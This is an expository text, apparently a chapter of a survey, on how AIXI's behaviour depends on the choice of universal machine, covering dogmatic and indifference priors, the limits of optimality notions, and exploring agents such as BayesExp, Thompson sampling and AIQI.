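Each universal machine gives AIXI a different prior, and Hutter expected the differences to matter only slightly. The invariance theorem supports this for prediction, since changing the machine shifts the bound on total error by at most a constant. In their 2015 paper on bad universal priors, Leike and Hutter prove that no such theorem can hold for AIXI in general, because on some machines AIXI follows a poor policy indefinitely.

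A predictor can recover from a bad choice of universal machine as it receives more data. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how bad the choice can be. If a string s records a million tosses of a fair coin, it almost certainly has no short program on an ordinary universal machine, so its probability there is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine could print s if its program is 0, and run the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if the program begins with 1. This machine would also be universal, but it would give s a probability of more than 1/2.

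Suppose we use the same trick in a machine for sequence prediction, putting half of the prior on s. The predictor is at first fairly sure that it will see s. As soon as one symbol differs from s, that half of the prior drops out, and the predictions are then exactly those of the ordinary machine. The total logarithmic loss is never more than one bit higher than the ordinary machine's.

An agent gets no such correction for actions it doesn't take, so it can hold a false belief about them forever. The agent that gave a good arm a weight of 0.05 and never tried it is a mild example of this.

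### A machine that scrambles the actions

Leike and Hutter's first example is the indifference prior, for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and U is an ordinary universal machine. The new machine, U′, reads the first m bits of its program as a key s and runs the rest of the program, p, on U. At each step it checks one bit of the key. If the bit is 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to U:

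U′(sp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, a₁…aₜ xor s₁…sₜ),

where the xor of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same.

The key comes from random bits, so all keys are equally likely. With a lifetime of two steps there are four keys, and the table lists the actions that reach U.

| Key | Agent plays 00 | Agent plays 01 | Agent plays 10 | Agent plays 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
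| 01 | 01 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 00 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 01 | 00 |

Each column contains all four sequences exactly once. Whatever the agent does, the actions that reach U are therefore as random as coin tosses. The mixture for U′ is

ξ′(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = 2^(−m) · Σ ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ s),

where the sum runs over all keys s. The agent's actions don't appear on the right, so under ξ′ they have no effect on the percepts. Every policy has the same value, which is the value that ξ gives to choosing actions at random. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

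The agent can't overcome this by learning. If one lever always gives a reward on U, the agent can tell from a reward whether the key swapped the levers at that step, but the key has a new random bit for the next step. With more than two actions, the machine can number them and add the key to the chosen action's number, wrapping around from the last action to the first.

Leike and Hutter call U′ unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the proof fails if the agent lives longer than m steps, because the key runs out. A machine with no short programs is also bad for prediction, since Solomonoff's bound then allows an error at each of the first m steps. The indifference prior therefore does not yet show that agents are worse off than predictors.

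### The dogmatic prior

The second example needs only a small change to the machine. For any computable policy π, such as "always pull the safe arm", define an environment ν as follows. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives every percept the same probability as ξ does. If the agent deviates, ν returns a blank observation and a reward of 0 from that step on. Leike and Hutter call such a world "hell". They call the resulting prior dogmatic because it makes the agent follow π, an arbitrary policy, to avoid hell.

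ν belongs to the class of environments that ξ covers. A program can check whether the agent has followed π, since π is computable, and it can approach the probabilities of ξ from below. The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

or ½ν + 0.05ξ for ε = 0.1. Every environment in ξ keeps at least a twentieth of its weight, so ξ′ is still a universal mixture.

Let h be any history in which the agent has followed π. The proof compares the value of continuing to follow π after h with the value of deviating from it.

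1. *Weights.* Since ν(h) = ξ(h), the mixture gives h a probability of 0.5 · ξ(h) + 0.05 · ξ(h) = 0.55 · ξ(h). By Bayes' rule, the weight of ν after h is 0.5/0.55, or about 0.909, and the weight of ξ is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.091. The probability of h has cancelled, so the weights are the same after every such history.
2. *Continuing.* If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ predict the same rewards. The value of π under ξ′ is therefore equal to its value under ξ.
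3. *Deviating.* If the agent takes any other action, ν gives it nothing, and ξ gives it at most 1, the highest possible value. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091.

So whenever π's expected value under ξ exceeds 0.1, π's action is the only optimal one. For other values of ε, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), so deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

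Suppose the safe arm always pays 0.5, and ξ is 99 percent certain that the other arm always pays 1. An agent using ξ would try the other arm at once. With ξ′ and the policy "always pull the safe arm", trying the other arm is worth at most 0.091 and staying is worth 0.5, so the agent never learns what the other arm pays. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, the agent tried the arm if its weight on the good version was above 1/11.

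No observation can weaken the agent's belief in hell while it obeys. Every percept it receives this way has the same probability under ν and ξ, so the odds stay at ten to one. They would stay there even if the agent saw other agents break the rule without being punished, because ν predicts those observations as well as ξ does. ν differs from ξ only in what it predicts will happen if the agent itself disobeys, and the agent never tests that prediction.

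The agent does leave π when the expected value of following it is low enough. If that value fell to 0.02 while ξ gave another action a value of 0.8, deviating would have an expected value of 0.073, so the agent would deviate. If the real world is not hell, the first percept with a positive reward after the agent deviates reduces the weight of ν to zero, and from then on the agent plans with ξ.

A smaller ε postpones that escape. There are finitely many histories of up to k steps, and ξ gives π a positive value after each of them, since some environments in ξ give reward 1 whatever the agent does. We can therefore choose ε below all these values, and the agent then follows π for at least k steps. With geometric discounting, rewards after step k contribute little to the value if k is large. So for every computable policy and every tolerance, there is a universal machine on which AIXI's value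 is within that tolerance of the policy's value in every environment.

If the agent's lifetime is finite, the same result holds exactly, and for every policy, because a program can store the policy's actions in a table. Each policy then has its own prior under which the policy's next action is always the only optimal one for an agent that has followed it so far. This differs from the indifference prior, which is a single prior that makes all policies optimal.

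### One correct bit in three

Suppose an agent predicts the next bit of a sequence and receives 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. Its average reward is 1/3, well above 0.1, so an agent with a dogmatic prior for π can go on getting two out of three bits wrong, even though tossing a coin would earn 1/2 on average.

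The agent has all the information it needs to do better, because a reward of 0 means the other bit was correct. ξ may therefore come to predict the sequence almost perfectly. But ξ has a weight of only 0.091, and the agent expects that it would lose all future reward if it gave a better answer.

The value of π depends on the length of the horizon. Just after a correct answer, the agent following π expects two wrong answers before the next correct one. Under geometric discounting, the value of π at that point is γ²/(1 + γ + γ²), which is 0.30 for γ = 0.9 and stays above 0.1 for any γ above about 0.4.

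With a constant horizon of one step, AIXI does succeed at this task, because it counts only the next reward. Leike and Hutter remark that such an agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Suppose ξ assigns probability p to π's recommended bit being correct. Following π is worth p. Giving the other answer is worth 0 in ν and 1 − p in ξ, for a weighted average of (1 − p)/11. The agent deviates once p falls below 1/12, which happens when it has learned that π is about to be wrong. It then receives a reward of 1, which rules out ν.

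In other tasks, the same prior can make AIXI forever pull one bandit arm, or go round a loop of states in a Markov decision process, provided that the arm or the loop gives some reward. This does not depend on AIXI being incomputable. Any Bayesian agent that plans ahead can have a dogmatic prior if its list of environments includes ones that punish it for departing from a given policy and we may choose the weights freely. Leike and Hutter mention an exception for Markov decision processes where the agent can always get back to any state, so that no punishment is permanent, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit.

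### How strange the machines are

We can try to exclude bad machines by measuring how hard it is to translate programs between them and an ordinary machine U. Leike and Hutter calculate how many extra bits a program needs when translated in each direction.

| Machine | Extra bits to run U on this machine | Extra bits to run this machine on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for m steps | m | A description of U and m, plus a constant |
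| Dogmatic prior for π and ε | log₂(1/ε), rounded up | A description of U, π and ε, plus a constant |

The indifference prior is expensive. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, every program for U needs 1,000 extra bits. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, the cost is only 4 bits. (A weight of exactly 0.05 would take 5 bits, but the machine can use one of the sixteen four-bit codes for ξ and the other fifteen for ν. Deviating is then worth at most 1/16.)

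In the other direction, the length of the translation depends mainly on π. A complicated policy needs a long description, but a policy such as "always take the first action" needs only a short one. A rule that both translations must be short would therefore exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but not dogmatic priors for simple policies. Even one bit is enough to do harm. With ξ′ = ½ν + ½ξ, the value of deviating is at most 0.5, so AIXI never leaves a policy while its expected reward under ξ is more than half the maximum.

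For a predictor, a 4-bit translation between universal machines raises the bound on the total squared error by at most 1.4, however long the sequence is. With the same translation, the agent that gets one bit in three right can lose two thirds of a point per step compared with perfect prediction, which adds up to 2,000 points over 3,000 steps. An invariance theorem for AIXI would need a constant that bounds all such losses, but none exists because the losses keep growing with the number of steps.

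*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice in algorithmic information theory, which is to treat the choice of universal machine as largely insignificant and to prove only theorems that hold for every such machine. By that standard, the convergence of AIXI's predictions along its own path counts as a result of the theory, but a statement about which action AIXI takes usually does not. Claims that AIXI is optimal also depend on the choice of machine, because they refer to a particular prior.

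### The search for a natural machine

As a way to choose a sensible machine, Hutter proposed in 2005 that the machine should have a short translation on a reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse requirement, but they point out that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

Other authors defend the general form of the prior. Meulemans and colleagues call weights based on Kolmogorov complexity a natural choice, although they also cite the dogmatic prior as a case where AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour. Genewein and colleagues say the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles of algorithmic information theory. These principles may explain why shorter programs should weigh more, but program length depends on the machine, and the dogmatic prior also comes from program lengths on a universal machine.

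Müller proposed weighting the machines themselves. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so machines that other machines often imitate by chance should get more weight. For example, the machine that prints the million random bits can imitate the ordinary machine if we put a single 1 in front of the program, but the ordinary machine can imitate it only if we supply the million bits.

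To make this precise, he defined a random walk over universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads one random bit, and its behaviour on the rest of its input defines the next machine. If only one of the two possible bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one. The strange machine becomes the ordinary one in one step, because after a 0 it can only print its string, so the walk takes the 1. Getting back requires a specific sequence of about a million bits. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights, and we could average over all machines without choosing one.

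Müller proves that no such shares exist. He constructs an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. After i random bits, Mᵢ turns into Mᵢ₊₁, unless all i bits are 0, in which case it turns into a fixed ordinary machine. The probability that the walk never leaves the chain is

(1 − ½)(1 − ¼)(1 − ⅛) … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 28.9 percent chance of moving along the chain forever, which is enough to reduce every machine's long-run share to zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

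A second proof suggests that the problem isn't specific to this random walk. If we apply a computable rule for renaming strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s, to everything a universal machine prints, we get another universal machine, and the network of machines looks the same from the new one. A string and its renamed version would therefore need the same probability. Since renaming can turn any string into infinitely many others, they would all need the same probability, which could only be zero.

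Müller gives the example of a box of gas. To measure its complexity, we have to encode the positions and velocities of its particles as a string, and we could list either first. No mathematical fact makes one encoding the right one. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. An agent's actions also need arbitrary labels, and the indifference prior uses this, since each of its keys relabels the actions.

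Stable weights exist for some smaller sets of machines. In one example, all the machines switch to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain word appears in the input, so the walk keeps returning to that machine. But somebody has to choose the word and the fixed machine, and renaming the outputs gives another set with equally good properties.

Young draws a related conclusion from the theorem that mixtures of universal priors are universal priors. If some class of machines has properties that help with prediction, we can't allow arbitrary weights within it, because they give back the full class of priors. Young also proposes learning the weights from a dataset, which amounts to switching to a machine that predicts that dataset better. But if an agent has a dogmatic prior, the data it gathers while obeying the policy that prior favours would leave the odds between ν and ξ unchanged.

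### Sterkenburg's case against a universal prior

Leike and Hutter's results concern actions, but Sterkenburg argues that no prior is universal even for prediction. Many Bayesians hold that a prior expresses assumptions that suit only some circumstances, and that nothing can justify it absolutely. Solomonoff's theory seems to be an exception, because it assumes only computability. Sterkenburg examines two ways to interpret that assumption.

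One assumption is that the world is computable. A mixture of all computable sources then learns every possible source. This is very general, but it is still an assumption about the world, and it is hard to test.

The other interpretation avoids this by restricting the predictors instead. Whatever the world is like, people can only use computable methods of prediction, so a universal method would do about as well as any of them. By dominance, no predictor in a mixture can ever beat the mixture by more than a fixed number of bits in logarithmic loss. This appears to give a universally optimal method without any assumption about the world.

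But the mixture must then be a method that people could use, and by Putnam's argument a mixture of all computable predictors isn't computable. That argument doesn't apply to M, but M's predictions are only limit computable. If we widen the class to all limit computable predictors, Putnam's argument applies again, this time to machines with a halting oracle. The same thing happens at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so however much we relax the definition of a usable method, the best method for the class falls outside it.

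Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method. One could defend M as the best available compromise, since it is nearly computable and learns every computable source, but Sterkenburg answers that we could just as well call it unsatisfactory on both counts.

Even if we accept M as an ideal, we still have to choose a universal machine. There are infinitely many Solomonoff priors, and the theory justifies them all equally, so the advice to approximate the ideal does not specify which one to approximate. The advice also excludes very little, because for any computable method, we can define a universal machine that runs this method first and, with a small enough limit on computation, runs nothing else. Every existing method then counts as an approximation of some Solomonoff prior. Someone might find good reasons to prefer one machine, but Sterkenburg thinks these would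 look much like arguments for a particular inductive bias, the kind of assumption the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Accessible information instead of simplicity

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept part of this criticism. They agree that "simplicity" can describe almost any preference, because every prior favours the strings that are short in some code. But they argue that learning needs a bias. Suppose a function maps the numbers 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range, and we know it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these facts, and each of the 19 possible values at 0 occurs in equally many of them. Past experience with other functions can't determine the value at 0 without a bias, since learning from past problems is itself a learning problem.

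They propose favouring predictors that are accessible to the observer. The text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but a person with an internet connection can obtain it with a short command. They represent everything the observer has access to as a long string q, called an information vantage point, and let the universal machine read q while it runs its random program. In the resulting prior, M^q, a program counts as short if it is short for someone who already has q.

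They prove that on any data x, a predictor p can beat M^q by at most

log₂( M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x) ) bits, plus a constant,

where M^(p,q) is the prior for an observer who has both p and q. The expression measures how much p reveals about x beyond what q already does. A predictor with next year's sports results in its code can do much better than M^q on those results. A predictor with ordinary code and a long list of unrelated random numbers cannot, however long the list is. A second theorem shows that a short program for writing predictors can't, on average, give them more information about the data than roughly its own length. Therefore, no method that people could realistically write from q does much better than M^q.

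Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "we need not worry about using the “wrong” universal computer", because q contains any better one the observer has access to. This gives a reason to prefer one prior over another, which Sterkenburg found missing. But the choice of machine remains. If q is finite, a universal machine that can read q is the same as another universal machine with q built in. The constants in the theorems also depend on the original machine. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest using one that everyone could agree on, perhaps because it is easy to build from the laws of physics.

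They also answer Sterkenburg's step from M to limit computable predictors. Such a predictor can learn a sequence that defeats M^q, but only by waiting for extremely slow programs to halt. If we stop it after t steps, the advantage it gains from its running time is at most about the number of bits needed to describe t. With k bits, we can describe a time as long as the longest run of any k-bit program that halts, and this time grows faster than any computable function of k. The longest such run for a Turing machine with two symbols and five states is 47,176,870 steps, and one known machine with six states runs for more steps than we could write in ordinary notation. M^q therefore remains a sensible benchmark for predictors that finish in a realistic time, although it doesn't meet Sterkenburg's requirement of being a method that someone could use.

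None of this protects an agent from a dogmatic prior. In the regret theorem, a prior's loss depends on how well it predicts the data that arrive. As long as the agent follows π, ξ′ and ξ give identical predictions for every percept, so their losses are equal once we rescale their weights to sum to one. A prior can therefore meet the standard that Ebtekar and colleagues set and still keep AIXI at one correct bit in three. Excluding such a prior would require a standard for what it predicts about actions the agent never takes.

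## Which optimality claims survive, and what added exploration restores

Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, and he supported this with several theorems. But some universal machines give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow almost any policy, so a theorem that holds for every universal machine can guarantee little about AIXI's behaviour.

### Pareto optimality

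A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal for every choice of universal machine because it maximizes weighted average performance over all environments, and every environment has positive weight. A policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would therefore have a higher average than AIXI, which is impossible.

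Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, even one that tries to collect as little reward as possible. Let π be any policy, and suppose that a rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then take different actions after some history h that both can reach. Let α be the action that π takes after h, and let μ be an environment that returns the percepts in h, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is α and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the assumption.

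If γ = 0.9 and the two policies first differ at step 5, they collect the same rewards for four steps. From step 5 on, the rival gets 0 at every step while the other policy gets 1. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the rival's value is lower by 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

Leike and Hutter call μ a "buddy environment" because π earns more reward in it than its rival does. μ is computable even if π is not, since its program only has to store one finite history and one action. It needs only finitely many internal states, so the result holds for classes much smaller than the class of all computable environments. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to any other policy.

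### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure of 2007 is a policy's value under the universal mixture ξ before the first action:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν, and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. AIXI maximizes this sum, so it has the highest score by definition. Hutter's theorem that AIXI is "balanced Pareto optimal" makes the same statement in other words.

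No policy scores exactly 0 or 1, because the mixture includes a world that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. An agent that minimizes expected reward gets the lowest score. Minimizing expected reward is as hard as maximizing it, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other.

Leike and Hutter show how much the score depends on the universal machine that sets the weights. Suppose AIXI's first action is a₁. A second universal mixture can give weight 0.99 to an environment where a₁ leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. It gives the remaining 0.01 to ξ, which adds at most seven bits to the length of every old program. Under the new mixture, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

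We can also keep the measure and change AIXI's machine. A computable policy can score within 0.005 of the minimum by storing the reward-minimizing agent's first actions in a table. With a dogmatic prior for this policy, AIXI's value stays within 0.005 of the policy's value in every environment, so AIXI scores within 0.01 of the minimum.

Finally, for any computable policy there is a machine on which that policy scores almost as high as possible. For example, suppose the policy is "do nothing" and the machine has a dogmatic prior for it. AIXI has the highest score on that machine, and "do nothing" scores within ε of AIXI.

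Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. People who agree on a universal Turing machine beforehand can still use the Legg-Hutter score to rank agents, but the ranking will depend on which environments have short programs on that machine.

### Convergence to the best achievable value

Asymptotic optimality avoids this problem because it is defined without a prior. It concerns the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value in the true environment, given the history so far. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if this gap goes to zero in each of them, along the histories that the policy itself produces.

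Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap to go to zero with probability one. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires only that the expected gap go to zero, and weak asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap's average over all steps so far go to zero with probability one. The last two allow infinitely many serious mistakes if the mistakes become rare enough.

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI fails even weak asymptotic optimality, whichever universal machine it uses. His proof starts with an environment μ where action β always gives a reward of 0.5. Action α leads to a stretch without reward, then returns the agent to where it started. The stretch gets longer over time, so an agent entering it at step t loses all but 1/t of its discounted future. With γ = 0.9, a stretch entered at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps.

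Suppose AIXI took α infinitely often. At each such step t, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, and by on-policy convergence its own estimate would also approach zero. But as in the proof that AIXI is incomputable, the weight of μ never falls below its prior weight w, so always taking β is worth at least w/2 under ξ. Once the estimate for taking α fell below w/2, AIXI would prefer always taking β. So there must be a step after which AIXI never takes α again.

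Now consider an environment that is identical to μ up to that step but where α gives a reward of 1 forever afterwards. AIXI sees the same percepts as in μ, so it keeps taking β, and its value stays at 0.5 when it could be 1. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect".

In this environment, a path that was useless yesterday may lead to a reward today, and an agent can find out only by following it to the end. Every agent must therefore keep exploring forever, each time for an entire effective horizon. If the path is still closed, each attempt lowers the agent's value below the optimum, but an agent that stops trying never discovers that the path has opened.

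Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. Kim and Lee cite a stronger form of the result, that for any ε below 1/4, deterministic policies cannot guarantee that the gap between their value and the optimal value eventually falls to ε. An agent can still make the average gap vanish by exploring less and less often, unless its horizon grows in proportion to its age. With the power discounting that gave a horizon of about 1,900 steps at step 100, an agent that began exploring at step 100 and continued for the full horizon would have used 95 percent of its steps so far on that one attempt.

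### Where the Bayes-optimal agent does converge

In some smaller classes of environments, an agent that maximizes expected reward already explores enough. Hutter's 2002 self-optimizing theorem shows that if a single policy's gap goes to zero in every environment of the class, on the histories the agent meets, then so does the gap of the Bayes-optimal policy for a mixture over that class.

The proof uses the fact that the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average value over the class. Its average gap is therefore at most that of the other policy, which goes to zero. Because the true environment keeps a positive weight, the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in that environment must also go to zero. For example, if the true environment has weight 0.05 and the average gap is 0.001, the gap there is at most 0.02.

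Hutter applied the theorem to finite Markov decision processes that are ergodic, meaning that under any policy the expected time to reach any state from any other is finite. Bellman's 1957 result on long-run returns relied on a similar condition. In an ergodic process, an agent can forget everything it has learned, explore from scratch, and reach a given accuracy in a fixed number of steps.

The effective horizon must also grow without limit, so that this exploration takes up a smaller and smaller share of the agent's future. One suitable discount function gives the reward at step t a weight of e^(−√t)/√t. For a tolerance of 0.05, its horizon is about 610 steps at step 10,000 and 6,000 steps at step one million. Exploring for 300 steps would take up about half of the first horizon and 5 percent of the second.

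The agent with a safe arm and an untried arm is a simple example, because two arms with fixed rewards form an ergodic process with a single state. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 0.05 on the good version of the untried arm, the agent never tries it. With the slower discounting, the weight needed to justify a pull falls towards zero, so the same agent tries the arm after roughly a hundred steps.

In this setting, a Bayesian agent approaches the value that dynamic programming would calculate from the true transition probabilities, without being given them. The result does not apply to AIXI, because its mixture includes every computable environment and no policy satisfies the theorem's condition in that larger class. The result also does not hold with a constant horizon, because a dogmatic prior can then keep the agent in one part of an ergodic process.

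### BayesExp

For larger classes, the remedy is to add exploration beyond what maximizes AIXI's expected reward. Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) switches between maximizing reward and maximizing information. It measures information as the expected drop in the entropy of its weights, where entropy is its uncertainty, in bits, about which environment it is in.

At each decision, BayesExp calculates how much information it could gain over the next effective horizon. If this is more than a threshold ε_t, it follows the most informative policy for that entire horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would. The threshold falls gradually towards zero.

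In the example with the weight of 0.05, the agent's uncertainty about the untried arm is about 0.29 bits, and one pull removes all of it. BayesExp therefore pulls the arm once the threshold is below 0.29, however little reward it expects. It would not explore an arm that only showed random patterns with known probabilities, because seeing them would not change its weights.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for every environment in its mixture, provided that its horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than the number of time steps elapsed. This holds for every choice of universal machine. A version that uses ε-optimal plans is also limit computable.

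### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed a simpler method in 1933 for choosing between treatments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights and acts as if that environment were the true one. In the version for general environments, it keeps acting on that draw for an entire effective horizon, then draws again.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues proved in 2016 that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment, with no condition on the discounting. The proof is statistical, but we can see roughly why it works in deterministic environments. If the sampled environment predicts more reward than the true one can give, the agent soon receives less than predicted and gives that environment less weight. If it predicts less, following its optimal policy may teach the agent nothing, but from time to time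 the agent samples another environment with a better policy and receives more reward than the first one predicted.

With a weight of 0.05 on the good version of the untried arm, the agent has a 5 percent chance of trying it each time it samples. If it samples every 22 steps, it has a 99.4 percent chance of trying the arm within 2,200 steps.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it can go on making the same kind of mistake forever. Suppose a reward might become available after any future step, and checking for it takes two moves. The agent always has some chance of sampling an environment where the reward has already appeared. After the first move, the best policy would be to turn back, but the agent is committed to the sampled plan. With γ = 0.9, its value is then at least 0.045 below optimal, and this happens infinitely often but less and less frequently.

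The early losses can also be large. Suppose one arm gives 0.99, one of 1,000 other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. Over 1,000 steps, a Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the 0.99 arm and loses 10 points compared with an agent that knew the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms on average and loses about 500 points.

### AIQI predicts its own returns

These agents all keep a mixture over environments and plan inside it. AIQI, or Universal AI with Q-Induction (Kim and Lee, 2026), does neither. It predicts Q, the value of taking a given action and then following a given policy, directly from its history.

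AIQI predicts its discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. This return can be computed only H steps later, so the agent cannot write a return after every action in its history and predict the next one. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each handles every N-th step. If H = 3 and N = 4, one predictor handles steps 1, 5, 9 and so on. At step 9, it can learn from the return for step 5, which depends on the rewards at steps 5, 6 and 7.

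Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture, but over rules for predicting returns instead of environments. At each step, AIQI does the following.

1. For every available action, calculate the average return that the responsible predictor expects.
2. With probability 1 − τ, take the action with the highest average. With probability τ, take a random action.
3. Receive the percept and add it to the history.

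AIQI's predictors estimate the value of its own policy without simulating the future at any step. Choosing the action with the highest estimate improves the policy, which then changes the returns. The proof requires random actions. Every action always has a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions, so every short plan has some chance of occurring, and the predictors must eventually be accurate about all of them.

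Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. With probability one, the gap between its value and the optimal value eventually stays below any given number above ε. Lattimore and Hutter's negative result does not apply because AIQI chooses some actions at random. The proof requires the exploration rate τ, 1/M (where M is the number of possible return values) and the reward ignored beyond H steps each to be at most ε(1 − γ)/10. It also requires N to be at least H + n, where n is the number of steps needed for γⁿ to fall to ε/5. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, AIQI can make at most one random choice per thousand steps on average, and needs at least 1,000 possible return values, H ≥ 66 and N ≥ 104.

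The guarantee does not specify when the bound starts to apply. With two actions and the settings above, it applies once the distance between the predicted and true probabilities is below about 10^(−129). The threshold is this small because the proof must allow for 39-step plans that the agent might follow only through random choices.

### The condition behind the proof

Kim and Lee assume a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's mixture must include the true probabilities of the returns AIQI will receive. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictors, so the condition refers to itself. A mixture over all computable rules would not be computable, and the returns of an agent that used it might not follow any rule in the mixture.

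One solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may consult the same device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. The condition holds if the mixture contains every rule that a program with this oracle can estimate, and the environment is one of those rules. Meulemans and colleagues use the same construction for agents that predict their own actions as part of the world.

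AIQI also lacks AIXI's guarantee for data that another agent generated. AIXI is self-optimizing on such data whenever a self-optimizing policy exists for it. AIQI may misjudge actions when it learns from such data, because it estimates each action's value as if the other agent will make all later choices.

For example, suppose each episode has two steps. Two correct actions in a row give a reward of 1, a correct first action followed by a wrong one gives 0, and a wrong first action always gives 0.3. The other agent follows a correct first action with a correct second one only 15 percent of the time. AIQI then learns that a correct first action is worth 0.15 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so it usually starts with a wrong action. A planner would account for its own choice of second action, so it would choose correctly both times and earn 1.

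The same technique repairs the optimality proof for Self-AIXI, the agent that replaces exhaustive search with predictions of its own actions. The original 2023 proof relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee consider unjustified. They add random actions with probability τ and prove a similar result without those assumptions, although Self-AIXI's mixture must still include its own policy. The remaining gap depends on τ.

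### A test of AIQI

Kim and Lee used context tree weighting for AIQI's predictors and compared the agent with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. They ran each agent eight times on each task and plotted its reward against running time. AIQI had the advantage on all three tasks because it spends no time on tree search.

MC-AIXI-CTW ran only 200 simulations per action in rock-paper-scissors and 40 in the grid, whereas Veness and colleagues had used 5,000 and 500 for near-optimal play. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW reaches optimal performance with far more computation. The AIQI program did not meet the conditions of the theorem, because it used N = H, only 9 or 13 possible returns, and a rate of random actions that started at 99.9 percent and fell over time. The experiment therefore shows that skipping the search saves time on small tasks, but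 it does not test the convergence result.

The following table compares the guarantees.

| Agent | What happens to the gap | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Stays at 1/2 in some computable environment | – |
| Bayes-optimal agent for ergodic processes | Goes to zero with probability one | Finite ergodic processes only, horizon grows without limit |
| BayesExp | Its average over time goes to zero with probability one | Environment in the mixture, horizon grows more slowly than age |
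| Thompson sampling | Its expected value goes to zero | Environment in the mixture |
| AIQI | Eventually at most about ε, with probability one | Grain of truth, geometric or faster discounting |

### Traps

All of these guarantees compare the agent with the best policy from its current situation. If the agent has made an irreversible mistake, even the best policy from there may earn very little reward, and the agent can match it easily.

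Suppose a safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The agent believes that pulling a second arm once will lead to a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.001, and to no reward ever again with probability 0.999. AIXI never pulls the second arm, because its expected value is 0.001 and the safe arm's is 0.5. BayesExp would gain about 0.011 bits from a pull, so it pulls the arm once its threshold falls below that. Thompson sampling has a 99.3 percent chance of pulling it within 5,000 samples. With τ = 0.001, AIQI has a 99.3 percent chance of pulling it within 10,000 steps through random choices alone.

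Each of the three agents then very probably receives nothing for the rest of its life. Every action is now equally bad, so the agent's gap is zero and it counts as optimal. AIXI would have kept collecting 0.5, but in the unlikely case that the arm was good, its gap would have stayed at 0.5 forever. An agent that must be asymptotically optimal in every environment cannot avoid such arms, because any of them might give a large reward. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp has to take actions that it "itself knows to very likely be extremely costly or dangerous".

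Another measure of performance is regret, which is the expected total reward over m steps of the best policy for the true environment, followed from the start, minus the agent's own. Regret therefore includes the reward lost by falling into a trap. No agent can keep regret low in every environment. For example, if action α leads to a reward of 1 forever and β to 0 forever in one environment, and the reverse holds in another, the agent has to guess which environment it is in. A deterministic agent will guess wrong in one of them and have a regret of m there.

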